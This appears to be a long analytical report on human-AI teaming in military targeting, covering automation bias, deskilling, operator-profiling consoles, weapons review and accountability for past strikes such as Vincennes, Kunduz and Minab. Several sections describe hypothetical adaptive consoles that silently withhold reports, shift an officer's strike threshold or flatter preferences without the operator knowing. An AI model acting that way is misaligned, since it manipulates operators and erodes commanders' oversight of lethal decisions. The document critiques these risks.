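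Training is harder to assess because the military and civilian experiments mostly used different tasks. The nine-country survey suggests that a little knowledge of AI may increase reliance on it. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25% for those with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. A short course on AI could therefore make some soldiers rely on it more, before further training makes them rely on it less. However, these figures count switching whether or not the advice was right, and the survey did not train anyone.

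The machines in the West Point experiment and Holbrook's also gave wrong advice about half the time, and an army would probably reject a system that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with ones whose accuracy varied. This finding supports the argument by Zerilli and co-authors that reliable AI can be the most dangerous. The cadets might therefore follow wrong advice more often if it came from a reliable system.

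A larger gap in the evidence concerns errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. The West Point experiment could not detect them because participants always received advice before they could revise an answer. Holbrook's robot always gave an opinion. The Australian trainees knew that some clips would have no labels, so a missing label did not suggest that the person was harmless. A console that withholds messages from a busy operator could cause such errors.

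### Explanations, training and attention

In the Israeli study, explanations helped correct algorithm aversion, but explanations can also cause automation bias. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and did not judge its content. It also cites a neuroradiology study in which fluent, detailed reasons from the language model GPT-4 led people to defer to wrong recommendations. An explanation that makes an officer as willing to trust the machine as a colleague may also make the officer more willing to accept the machine's mistakes.

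The content of the explanation therefore matters more than its length. According to *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that show where and why an AI might fail improve reliance more than general accounts of its reasoning. For example, a label reading "launcher, but the rear half is hidden" gives the operator something to check. The same review reports that making people engage with an explanation before they decide can reduce over-reliance. For lethal decisions, Holbrook and colleagues similarly suggest giving operators time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Both measures take time, which an operator facing an incoming missile may not have.

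Training has to address both over-reliance and under-reliance. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues argue that reducing automation bias will not necessarily reduce aversion, and that the two may need different remedies. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend adding scenarios with AI help to Australian military training so that operators learn the systems' limits. Their trainees' reaction to the first mistake suggests that soldiers may learn to dismiss a system that is usually right if exercises contain too many obvious failures.

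Another approach is to direct the operator's attention. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, studied pilots who had to monitor an autopilot during air combat while doing other tasks. The pilots flew live combat manoeuvres with simulated autonomous agents apparently in control, and the researchers recorded their gaze, head position, workload, performance and trust. Task performance and trust rose, and workload fell, when a system calibrated the pilots' attention.

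This could reduce errors of omission, because a pilot who looks at the autopilot at the right moment may notice a problem without an alarm. But more trust is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autopilot too little. A stricter test would be to make the autopilot fail occasionally and measure how soon pilots noticed.

### Advice fitted to the person

If a profile records how readily an operator accepts the machine's advice, the system could adapt its advice to that tendency. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* suggests that people who over-rely on AI may use the same kind of help differently from people who don't. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites research in which participants who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. A profile that includes actual scores could show overconfident operators which targets they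 tend to misjudge.

The same profile could also make wrong advice more persuasive. Suppose an operator is right about 75% of vehicles and a machine is independently right about 80%. When they disagree, the operator switches to the machine's answer half the time, whether or not it is right, and is correct 77.5% of the time overall. The system then learns what wording this operator finds convincing, and the operator switches 90% of the time, still regardless of whether the machine is right. Accuracy rises to 79.5%, so the adaptation seems to work.

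Now suppose an enemy uses decoys that cut the machine's accuracy to 60%. The operator would get 67.5% of vehicles right with the original advice but only 61.5% with the persuasive advice. Working alone, the operator would still be right about 75% of them. The persuasive advice makes the operator follow the machine more often without getting any better at recognising its errors. This also makes the operator's agreement with the machine less useful as evidence.

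Advice could instead help the operator tell good recommendations from bad. If the operator accepted 90% of the machine's correct recommendations and only 30% of its wrong ones when the two disagreed, accuracy would be 88.5% on an ordinary day and 79.5% against the decoys.

A system needs to observe how each person responds to wrong advice to tell these outcomes apart, and such cases are scarce. On average, the West Point cadets each received wrong AI advice in an easy round only about once. That was enough to compare cadets with civilians, but not to estimate one cadet's tendency to defer. Instructors could plant errors in exercises, but operators who discovered this might trust the real system less or behave differently when they suspected a test.

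The West Point, Israeli and Australian experiments did not tailor advice to individuals, so they do not show whether tailoring would improve soldiers' judgement or only make them more compliant. *Adjust for Trust* studied assistance that responds to the user's trust, but its tasks included medical diagnosis, not targeting. A military trial could give some soldiers tailored advice and others the same machine's standard advice, with some wrong recommendations in both. Researchers would have to report how often each group accepted the wrong recommendations, because the persuasive system in the example above would look better if judged by average accuracy on ordinary days.

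## What happens to skill and judgement when a machine covers for its operator?

An operator who accepts nearly all of a machine's advice on hard cases gets little practice deciding them alone. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits long before software could profile individual operators. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people the rest, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails. But people lose skills they do not use. An experienced plant operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the process swings around the target. After a long time watching automatic controls, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. People usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

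Operators' knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over without warning can't do this. She also reports a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would never acquire. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may therefore need the most investment in training.

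Hidden compensation makes the problem worse because people do not know they need the training. Bainbridge writes that automatic controls can "camouflage" a fault in a plant by correcting for it, so the readings look normal until the fault is too large to control. Compensation can also hide an operator's weakness. If a console quietly gives an operator's reports less weight, the operator sees few bad results and the commander sees a crew that performs well, so neither sees a need for practice or training. Bainbridge cites research showing that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they will have the same problems as a human team with no clear division of responsibility.

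### How the compensation loop works

Suppose a drone operator notices 70 of every 100 warnings at the edge of the screen in time to act. The console then starts to play a tone whenever the operator has not looked at a warning within two seconds, and the operator now acts on 98 in time. The operator learns to expect the tone and checks the edge of the screen less often. After some months, the operator would notice only 55 in time without the tone.

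If the profile counts only the warnings that the operator noticed before the tone, it rates the operator as weaker than before. The system then plays the tone after one second instead of two. This leaves the operator less time to notice a warning without help, so the next score is lower even if the operator's ability has not changed. Eventually the tone plays with every warning, and the profile gains no new evidence of what the operator can do alone.

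If the profile instead counts every warning the operator acted on, it records an improvement from 70 to 98. The system may then withdraw the tone as unnecessary, which leaves the operator worse off than before the help began. New misses bring the tone back, and the help could switch on and off for months without anyone deciding that it should. A commander who trusts the score of 98 might also post the operator to a unit whose consoles have no tone.

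The drop from 70 to 55 may not be a loss of skill. Checking the edge less often is sensible while the tone works, and the operator might return to the old habit within a day of losing the tone. Only a test without the tone would show whether the skill has been lost. No published study appears to have followed this loop in a working military system, so it remains a prediction.

### Doctors who worked without AI again

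The best recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that detects possible growths during the examination. The researchers compared examinations performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

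*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. In an interview published in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said they had not expected such a large drop among doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Romańczyk suspects that overreliance on AI was partly to blame, according to Rogelberg (2025).

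The study does not prove that AI caused the drop. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from those examined before, and the season or other trends may have contributed. The study also covered only a few months in one country. The review found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

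*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, not significantly different from the start. For experienced doctors it hardly changed, at 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after.

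Timing may explain the conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured how they did without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that skills may recover some time after doctors stop using AI. That would reassure an army that has weeks to retrain its operators, but a soldier whose console fails mid-shift is more like the Polish doctors.

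The Norwegian result is also less reassuring than it looks. Experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, which would make them unlikely to become dependent on it. The figures for this group are also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study in which doctors with high detection rates improved faster at working without AI after it was introduced, while those with low rates did not improve significantly. Compensation by a machine is aimed at weak performers, so this pattern would matter if it held for soldiers. However, other influences over the three years could have produced it. None of these studies tested help that adapts to the individual.

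### What armed forces know about skill loss

Military evidence is thinner and mostly concerns navigation. In *Have Soldiers Forgotten How to Use a Map and Compass?*, Beynon (2022) reported that many US soldiers were failing a land-navigation test that they did not have to pass to graduate. Relying on GPS may have weakened their skills, or they may never have learned to navigate well.

A Pentagon-funded study at the University of Texas at Arlington may provide better evidence. *UTA examines risks of GPS reliance in military* (Davison, 2026) describes it as a one-year, $199,940 project starting on 1 August 2026. Undergraduate volunteers will explore a small virtual city with different kinds of navigation support, and the researchers will then remove the support and test what the volunteers remember. Army Times reports that results are due by summer 2027.

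Hunter Ball, one of the study's leaders, is also interested in differences between individuals. In Seck's *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (2026), he says that a person with low cognitive ability might always rely on the aid and benefit a lot from it, but would suffer badly when it failed. If this is right, the soldiers whom the aid helps most also most need practice without it.

Judgement is harder to test than navigation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that commanders develop intuition through practice and keep it through experience. They say automation bias erodes this intuition by replacing judgement with deference. Their argument is theoretical and draws on the nineteenth-century strategist Carl von Clausewitz.

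The US Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* describes a question that AI wrote for a test on military doctrine using an outdated manual. The person creating the test caught the error only because they were an expert on the subject. If writing such questions is part of how people become experts, handing the work to AI could leave fewer people able to catch such errors.

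### When caution looks like weakness

A profile may record an operator's style as a weakness when that style reflects a moral judgement. Suppose an officer takes longer than colleagues to review proposed strikes and rejects more of them. A profile that scores operators on speed and agreement with the rest of the unit will rate this officer as weak. The officer may be bad at recognising hostile vehicles, or may recognise them well but want more certainty before anyone fires.

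A simplified rule from decision theory separates the two. If *p* is the probability that a vehicle is hostile, striking it is worthwhile when

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *C* ÷ *M*

Here *C* is how bad it is to strike a civilian vehicle, and *M* is how bad it is to let a hostile one go. An officer who approves strikes only above 90% is treating a wrongful strike as nine times as bad as a missed launcher, while colleagues who approve them above 75% are treating it as three times as bad. If the system nudges the cautious officer towards 75%, perhaps by making doubtful evidence less prominent, it lowers that ratio from nine towards three and so changes a moral judgement, and the officer may never know.

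Approval rates alone cannot show whether an officer differs from colleagues in estimating *p* or in weighing *C* against *M*. The army could find out by asking officers to give a probability as well as a decision during exercises. If an officer rates vehicles as 60% likely to be hostile and 85% of them are, the officer is underestimating the threat, and training can help. If the estimates are accurate, the officer has no error of perception to correct.

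An army may still want all its officers to use the same threshold, and too much caution can get soldiers killed. A commander can set that threshold openly so that officers can object to it, which they cannot do if software adjusts each of them separately without telling them.

Slowness is just as ambiguous. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors typically took ten minutes to inspect the bowel and the experienced ones nine, and the less experienced doctors recorded polyps in more examinations in every phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the less experienced doctors may have looked more carefully or overestimated the size of small polyps. A score based on speed would have ranked them lower whichever explanation was right.

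### Machines that echo preferences

A system can also learn what a person likes and give them more of it. Suppose a planning assistant learns that an officer chooses a flanking attack in 60% of exercises, so it starts offering a flanking plan first. The officer accepts it in a quarter of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen something else. Flanking attacks now make up 70% of the officer's choices, and the profile records a stronger preference. The assistant's own suggestions caused the increase, but the new profile will make it favour flanking attacks even more.

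Each suggestion may feel like a second opinion to the officer. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) quotes a Princeton paper on flattering chatbots, which found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident while "bringing them no closer to the truth". The article also describes research at Wharton in which people spent less and less time checking a language model's answers and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Both findings concern general language models, but military planning tools increasingly use the same technology.

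Adapting to an operator's preferences is most dangerous when those preferences concern how much harm is acceptable. A co-learning system has been proposed for proportionality assessments. If it also learned how much civilian harm an officer usually accepts and framed its assessments to match, it would present the officer's past decisions as independent support for the next one.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry about what they call algorithmic monoculture, in which commanders who all use the same model lose the variety of thinking that lets some of them see what it misses. A personalised assistant might preserve differences between commanders, but it could also make each of them more set in their ways and easier for an enemy to predict. The assistant would reduce both risks if it asked for the commander's own plan first and then offered the strongest alternative.

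### How help can preserve skill

Losing a skill is not always harmful. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn argues that AI ideally lets people hand over technical detail and spend more time on higher-level choices, such as whether an attack complies with the laws of war.

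Bainbridge cites evidence that pilots reported planning further ahead when they had an autopilot during an emergency in the aircraft, perhaps because they no longer had to fly by hand. When the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft, they reported planning less with the autopilot, presumably because it was dealing with those conditions. So relief from routine work can free attention for a problem, but people may think less about a problem that the machine handles for them.

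A profile can also guide training, which is the strongest argument for keeping one. Most soldiers practise whatever the course covers, but a profile could show one operator that most of their false alarms involve farm trucks at dusk, and an instructor could set exercises on those cases. The console could give less help as the operator improves. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better with AI and showed no clear loss after it was gone, which modestly supports this approach.

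The same operator profile could be used either to train the operator or to compensate silently for their weaknesses. Compensation is easier because it works immediately, whereas training takes the operator away from the console for days. A busy unit will probably choose compensation unless someone requires it to do both.

### Which skills must soldiers keep?

Reid (2026), in *What Must a Soldier Still Know?*, proposes that the US Army draw a "competence line". Leaders would decide which tasks to give to machines, which to share between people and machines, and which skills soldiers must be able to use without a machine. Commanders would then train and test their soldiers accordingly.

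The list of skills soldiers need is growing. Sampson (2026), in *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy*, reports a renewed emphasis on basic soldiering skills for battlefields where GPS and radio may not work. Two months earlier, Stassis (2026), in *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say*, reported calls for soldiers to learn to work with uncrewed systems. Training time is limited, so an army has to decide which skills it can let lapse.

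Bainbridge's analysis suggests testing whether a person would have time to use a skill after the machine failed. Failures that develop within seconds, she argues, need a reliable automatic response. A catapult launch is over too quickly for a pilot's manual skill to be a good backup. A patrol that loses GPS has time to use a map, so navigation passes the test. Judging whether a vehicle is civilian also passes if the operator can wait.

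An operator-adaptive system complicates Reid's proposal because a commander draws the line for a whole formation, while the system could move it for each soldier and move it again later. Two gunners with the same job and certificate might have very different abilities without the system's help.

In June, Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton introduced a bill in the US Senate, the *Warfighter Artificial Intelligence Readiness and Preparedness Act of 2026*, that would require the Pentagon to measure such skill loss. Researchers would measure people's performance before they use AI, while they use it and after it is removed, and then record how long they take to recover. The Pentagon would also identify the jobs most vulnerable to skill loss and report on long-term studies within three years of the law's enactment. Senator Kelly's office (2026) says the annual defence bill for 2027 includes key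 provisions of the bill, among them the assessment of skill retention.

Measuring soldiers' unaided skill before AI arrives matters most for operator-adaptive systems, because nobody can reconstruct it afterwards. Skill would need to be measured for each person, not just by job, since the system helps people in the same job differently. This takes a lot of data. A unit would need about 200 unaided cases from one operator before the system arrived and another 200 afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting, with a conventional statistical test, that the operator's hit rate had fallen from 90% to 80%.

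Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if manual control is impractical. Unaided work on live targets could lead to deaths, so an army would have to use recorded images or simulators. At ten unaided images a month, one operator would need 20 months to produce the second set of 200. A unit of 20 operators would produce it in a month, which would be enough to detect a fall in the unit's average but not to identify whose skill had declined.

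## Can people test and control a system that keeps changing?

A console that updates its profile of an operator every week will change about 87 times in the 20 months an army would need to collect 200 images the operator has assessed without aid. By then the army would know more about the operator's own skill, but nobody would have tested the version of the console the operator was using.

The debate over the term "meaningful human control" has not reached a consensus (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). The term usually implies that the people in charge understand what the weapon will do, have time to decide and have the power to intervene. A machine that adapts to its operator can undermine all three conditions while working exactly as its designers intended.

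### What control requires

Operators normally learn how a system behaves through training. An instructor can explain a targeting program to a whole class because every copy behaves the same way, but an adaptive console may behave differently for each student. One operator's console might play a tone for every warning, while another's plays it only for warnings the operator has not looked at. Silence at the first console means there is no warning, but at the second the eye tracker may have recorded a glance at a warning the operator did not take in. If an overnight update switches the first operator to the second arrangement, that operator may go on assuming that silence means there is no warning.

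Adaptation can give an operator more or less time to decide. Software that takes over the radio lets a busy operator look at a target for longer. But suppose drones are 90 seconds from their target when a report arrives that the target has moved, and the operator needs 40 seconds to check it. If the console holds the report for 60 seconds because the operator is busy, only 30 seconds remain, which is too little time to check the report before the attack.

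The power to intervene is of little use if the operator sees no reason to use it. A stop button would not have helped the drone operator who never learned that the tanks had scattered. Switching off the adaptation may not restore control either, because an operator who has relied on a tone for months may miss more warnings without it, at least at first.

### 26,000 versions a year

An army with 500 operators and weekly profile updates would create 26,000 operator-specific versions of its system in a year. This counts only changes to the profile. A console that holds back messages whenever workload passes a fixed level may change its behaviour every minute, but testers can treat it as one version and test it at low, medium and high workload. A profile update creates a new version because it can change that level.

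To be 95% confident that a dangerous error happens in fewer than one case in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 cases in a row without one. Testing 26,000 versions a year would therefore take 78 million cases. Computers can run tests that involve only the software, but those tests can't show how a particular operator will react to it. Operators would have to take part in the tests themselves, and at ten seconds a case, each would spend more than eight hours a week on them. A test of 200 cases would take only 33 minutes, but a version that went wrong once in 100 cases would still pass without an error about 13% of the time.

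Most of the 26,000 versions would be nearly identical, so testing them all would be wasteful, but it is hard to know which differences matter. In the earlier example, the system recommended a strike if it calculated at least a 90% probability that a vehicle was hostile. Suppose the operator and the machine both flag a vehicle. Cutting the operator's estimated false-alarm rate from 30% to 15% would raise that probability from 75% to 86%, which would not change the recommendation. Cutting the estimate from 11% to 10% would raise the probability to the 90% threshold, and the system would recommend a strike.

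In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes testing in realistic and variable conditions as essential to meaningful human control. Ukraine's delegate similarly said at talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). For a system that adapts to its operator, those circumstances include the particular operator.

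### When a change needs a new review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting the victims of war, requires states to review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Ukraine's delegate said that some countries outside the protocol have effective review procedures, while some members have none.

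A lawyer can review the limits within which the system may change, even though its later versions do not exist yet. The review could cover what the console records about an operator, what it can change in response, and what happens if it loads the wrong person's profile. It could also require test results for the most extreme settings. Approval would then cover every version in between, provided that the extremes are the worst cases. They may not be, because operators might cope well with a console that shows everything and with one that filters heavily, but misjudge one that filters occasionally.

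Any change beyond the approved limits should require a new review. For other changes, the Geneva talks offer a possible test. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the group of governmental experts that conducts the talks, calls on states to review modifications that have a significant impact on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. Britain preferred "material impact", which it said was more familiar in legal reviews. The chair later explained, in a United Nations transcript, that the revised draft used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were too ambiguous.

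Small changes can add up. If Operator A's estimated false-alarm rate falls by one percentage point a week, it will go from 30% to 10% in 20 weeks, and the console will start to recommend strikes that it would not have recommended before. A may have improved, in which case the new recommendations are sound. But reviewers who compare each version only with the previous week's will see 20 minor updates. They need to compare each version with the one they last approved.

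It is also unclear which systems need a review. The experts' report of 4 September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A console that can only advise a person does not fit this description. One that could also fire by itself if its operator collapsed would probably fit, even if no army ever used that function, because, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that what matters is what a system can do.

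In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the description could cover much more. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The new wording requires only that they operate together. Sari writes that equipment that may only feed information to an autonomous weapon could therefore need an Article 36 review, though it is not clear that the experts intended this. On that reading, software that profiles the people supplying targets to such a weapon might also need a review.

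### What each remedy costs

An army could freeze profiles before each mission. If it updated them only four times a year, 500 operators would produce 2,000 versions instead of 26,000, and each operator could get used to a new version before using it in combat. But frozen profiles go out of date, so the console would keep giving full weight to the reports of an operator who had become exhausted. The army could let the console reduce the weight of an operator's reports during a mission but never increase it. That would prevent some wrongful strikes but let more real launchers escape.

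Limits on adaptation reduce the number of versions further. If a profile can choose only among three tone delays and three brightness levels, it has nine possible combinations, and testing each with 3,000 cases would take 27,000 cases. The army could also forbid some changes, for example by letting the console delay routine messages but never a report that a target has moved. This works only if the software recognises such a report, and the drone console in the earlier example had classed it as routine. Tight limits also give the least help to operators who differ most from the average, and these may be the operators the army most wanted to help.

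Operators may not notice a change unless someone tells them, as the Dutch flight-training trial showed. A start-of-shift notice that the tone now plays after one second instead of two would take only a moment to read. Announcing changes during an engagement is harder because it would interrupt operators when they are busiest. A small counter showing how many messages the console is holding back would be less distracting, and would have shown the drone operator that there was something to read.

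Letting operators refuse help keeps them in charge. Pilots' reluctance to use early cockpit assistants without an override suggests that many operators would insist on being able to refuse. But refusing takes time, and an overconfident operator could turn off help that they need. Operators may also hesitate to refuse if they expect their commanders to see a record of it.

Testing the person and the machine together is the most direct remedy, because it measures how they perform as a team. But it takes operators away from their work, so an army would probably test only a sample. If 60 randomly chosen pairs of operator and console all pass, the army can be about 95% confident that no more than 5% of all pairs would fail. Among 500 pairs, as many as 25 could still fail, and the army would not know which ones.

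These remedies work better together. Joint tests are of little use if the console changes the following week, so an army that wants to rely on them has to freeze the profiles or keep later changes within tested limits. Telling operators about changes takes so little effort that there is no good reason not to do it.

### Learning together

Clara Maathuis and Kasper Cools propose a more flexible arrangement in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*. Their 2025 model lets the person and the machine go on learning from each other but varies how much authority the machine has. It has four parts: adjustable autonomy, several layers of oversight, feedback in both directions, and joint decisions in which the machine gives its confidence and reasons. The machine's authority, *U*, changes at the rate

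*k*<sub>1</sub>*T* + *k*<sub>2</sub>*S* − *k*<sub>3</sub>*σ*

*T* is the person's trust in the machine, *S* is how far the two share the same picture of the situation, and *σ* is the uncertainty of the environment. The *k* values set the weight of each. The machine gains authority as trust and shared awareness grow, and loses it as the environment becomes more uncertain.

Maathuis and Cools simulated the planning of a cyberattack on air defences in a coastal city, an attack that might also cut off hospitals' data links. For the first 30 minutes, human expertise, machine competence and trust all rose. Then trust collapsed faster than the oversight process could reduce the machine's autonomy, and the machine abruptly lost its authority. The expected military advantage became negative, while the expected harm to civilians stayed high.

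Maathuis and Cools conclude that the model is effective, but this run is more useful as a warning that a sudden transfer of authority can itself cause a failure. It simulated one hypothetical strike with starting values they chose, so it tested the equations rather than people. One of the equations also looks wrong. As printed, one of its terms makes the person's workload fall faster the more work they do by hand, although Maathuis and Cools describe that term as the relief that automation provides.

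Unusually, the model reduces the machine's authority and slows the flow of tasks when workload passes a safety threshold. The Communications Scheduler, by contrast, took on more work when a soldier was overloaded. Slowing the flow of tasks is sometimes possible for a planning staff but not for a pilot under attack.

### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues think control is the wrong goal for highly autonomous machines, because it assumes simple machines and close supervision. They propose meaningful human command, which they base on mission command, an approach many Western armed forces say they follow. In mission command, commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. The commander states the purpose, assigns roles, sets rules and limits, and monitors progress.

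Under mission command, a commander could order an operator-adaptive console to relieve overloaded operators but never to hide a report about civilians. That is more realistic than expecting the commander to understand 500 profiles. However, mission command depends on trust, and Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use, ties trust to competence at an assigned task. A console's competence in January may not carry over to the version in use in June. Human subordinates also change, but a commander can ask them why they have started doing something differently.

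A console that has learned which reports its commander tends to find unimportant may leave those reports out of the picture the commander uses to monitor progress. The commander would then be judging the console partly on information it had selected.

Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. They illustrate their proposal with a vignette rather than an experiment, so nobody yet knows whether commanders who worked this way would notice a machine's errors faster or more slowly than commanders who supervised it closely.

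### What the current rules cover

None of the main American, British, NATO or Geneva texts appears to have a specific rule for machines that adapt to the individual user. Some of their general requirements still apply.

The US directive on autonomous weapons (3000.09) requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and further testing if a system changes after its initial operational tests. The testing rule, taken literally, could require 26,000 new tests a year, unless officials decided that an update within approved limits did not count as a change to the system. The directive applies to weapon systems, so it may not cover separate software that only advises a person.

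As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. The update ordered in June was due by early September, so these requirements may have changed.

A 2022 British defence policy requires officials to consider an AI system's effects on people throughout the system's life and to ensure that the relevant individuals understand the system. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use call for well-defined uses, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. An army could apply these principles to operator profiles, but the principles do not specify how much a profile may change before someone has to retest the system.

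The Geneva draft of December 2025 comes closest to a limit on adaptation. It calls on states to ensure that an autonomous weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. If "mission parameters" means things like the target types, area and duration of an attack, a console could use an operator profile to hide a report or give the operator's warnings less weight without changing any of them. Shortly before the experts adopted their report, Turkey recorded its view that this provision does not prevent a system from acting autonomously within limits a person has already authorised.

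The draft also calls for understandable interfaces, training in a system's capabilities and limitations, and measures against automation bias. These provisions could cover some effects of adaptation, but an interface that is easy to understand at first may behave differently after it adapts.

On 21 November 2026, the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the conference works by consensus and that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia blocked negotiations on a binding treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The members will not decide whether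 the instrument is binding until the experts have drafted it.

The experts could use those two years to extend the limit on self-modification beyond a weapon's mission parameters to the information the weapon gives its operator. Even then, the instrument might not apply to a console that only advises, because it covers weapons that can attack without an operator's intervention.

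## Who was held to account after past failures of human-machine teams?

International rules on autonomous weapons may never cover software that only advises people, yet in several accidents people acted on a machine's output, or against it, and killed the wrong people. Four such cases involved US forces: the warship USS Vincennes in 1988, Patriot missile batteries in 2003, a gunship over the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, and the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. These cases show how a military assigns blame when people and machines fail together, but none is known to have involved a system that adapts to its operator, so they do not show how adaptation would affect the outcome.

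### The Vincennes, the Patriots and Kunduz

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and transmitting a military one. The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, attributed these errors to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack. Reviewers also wanted better displays, because the large screens did not show altitude. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, likewise writes that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

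Fogarty recommended a letter of censure for the officer coordinating air defence, but the Pentagon dropped it. The captain later received a medal for his period in command. The United States eventually paid compensation to the victims' families but penalised no individual.

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system classified the Tornado as a missile aimed at radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide before they fired. In the F/A-18 case, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for recognising missiles were too broad, that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. There appears to be no public record of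 anyone being punished for either shootdown.

At Kunduz, the crew of an American gunship was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. From a distance, the aircraft's targeting system directed them to an empty field, so they searched for a building that matched a verbal description and chose a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières. When the aircraft came closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target. They had taken off without a full briefing or a list of protected sites. Their headquarters had such a list and received the hospital's coordinates just before the attack, but did not notice the match.

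*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) recounts what the United States called a "tragic incident", in which at least 42 people died. Military investigators blamed human error made worse by equipment failures. Sixteen service members, including a general, received administrative penalties ranging from counselling to removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges.

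### How a school stayed on the target list

The Minab strike is the most recent case and involved the most software. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the time at about 10:45 a.m.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives the lowest figure, including 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). In a July letter to the Pentagon, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited reports of at least 175 deaths. The highest figure is the sum of the 168 children and 14 adults that Iranian state media reported killed.

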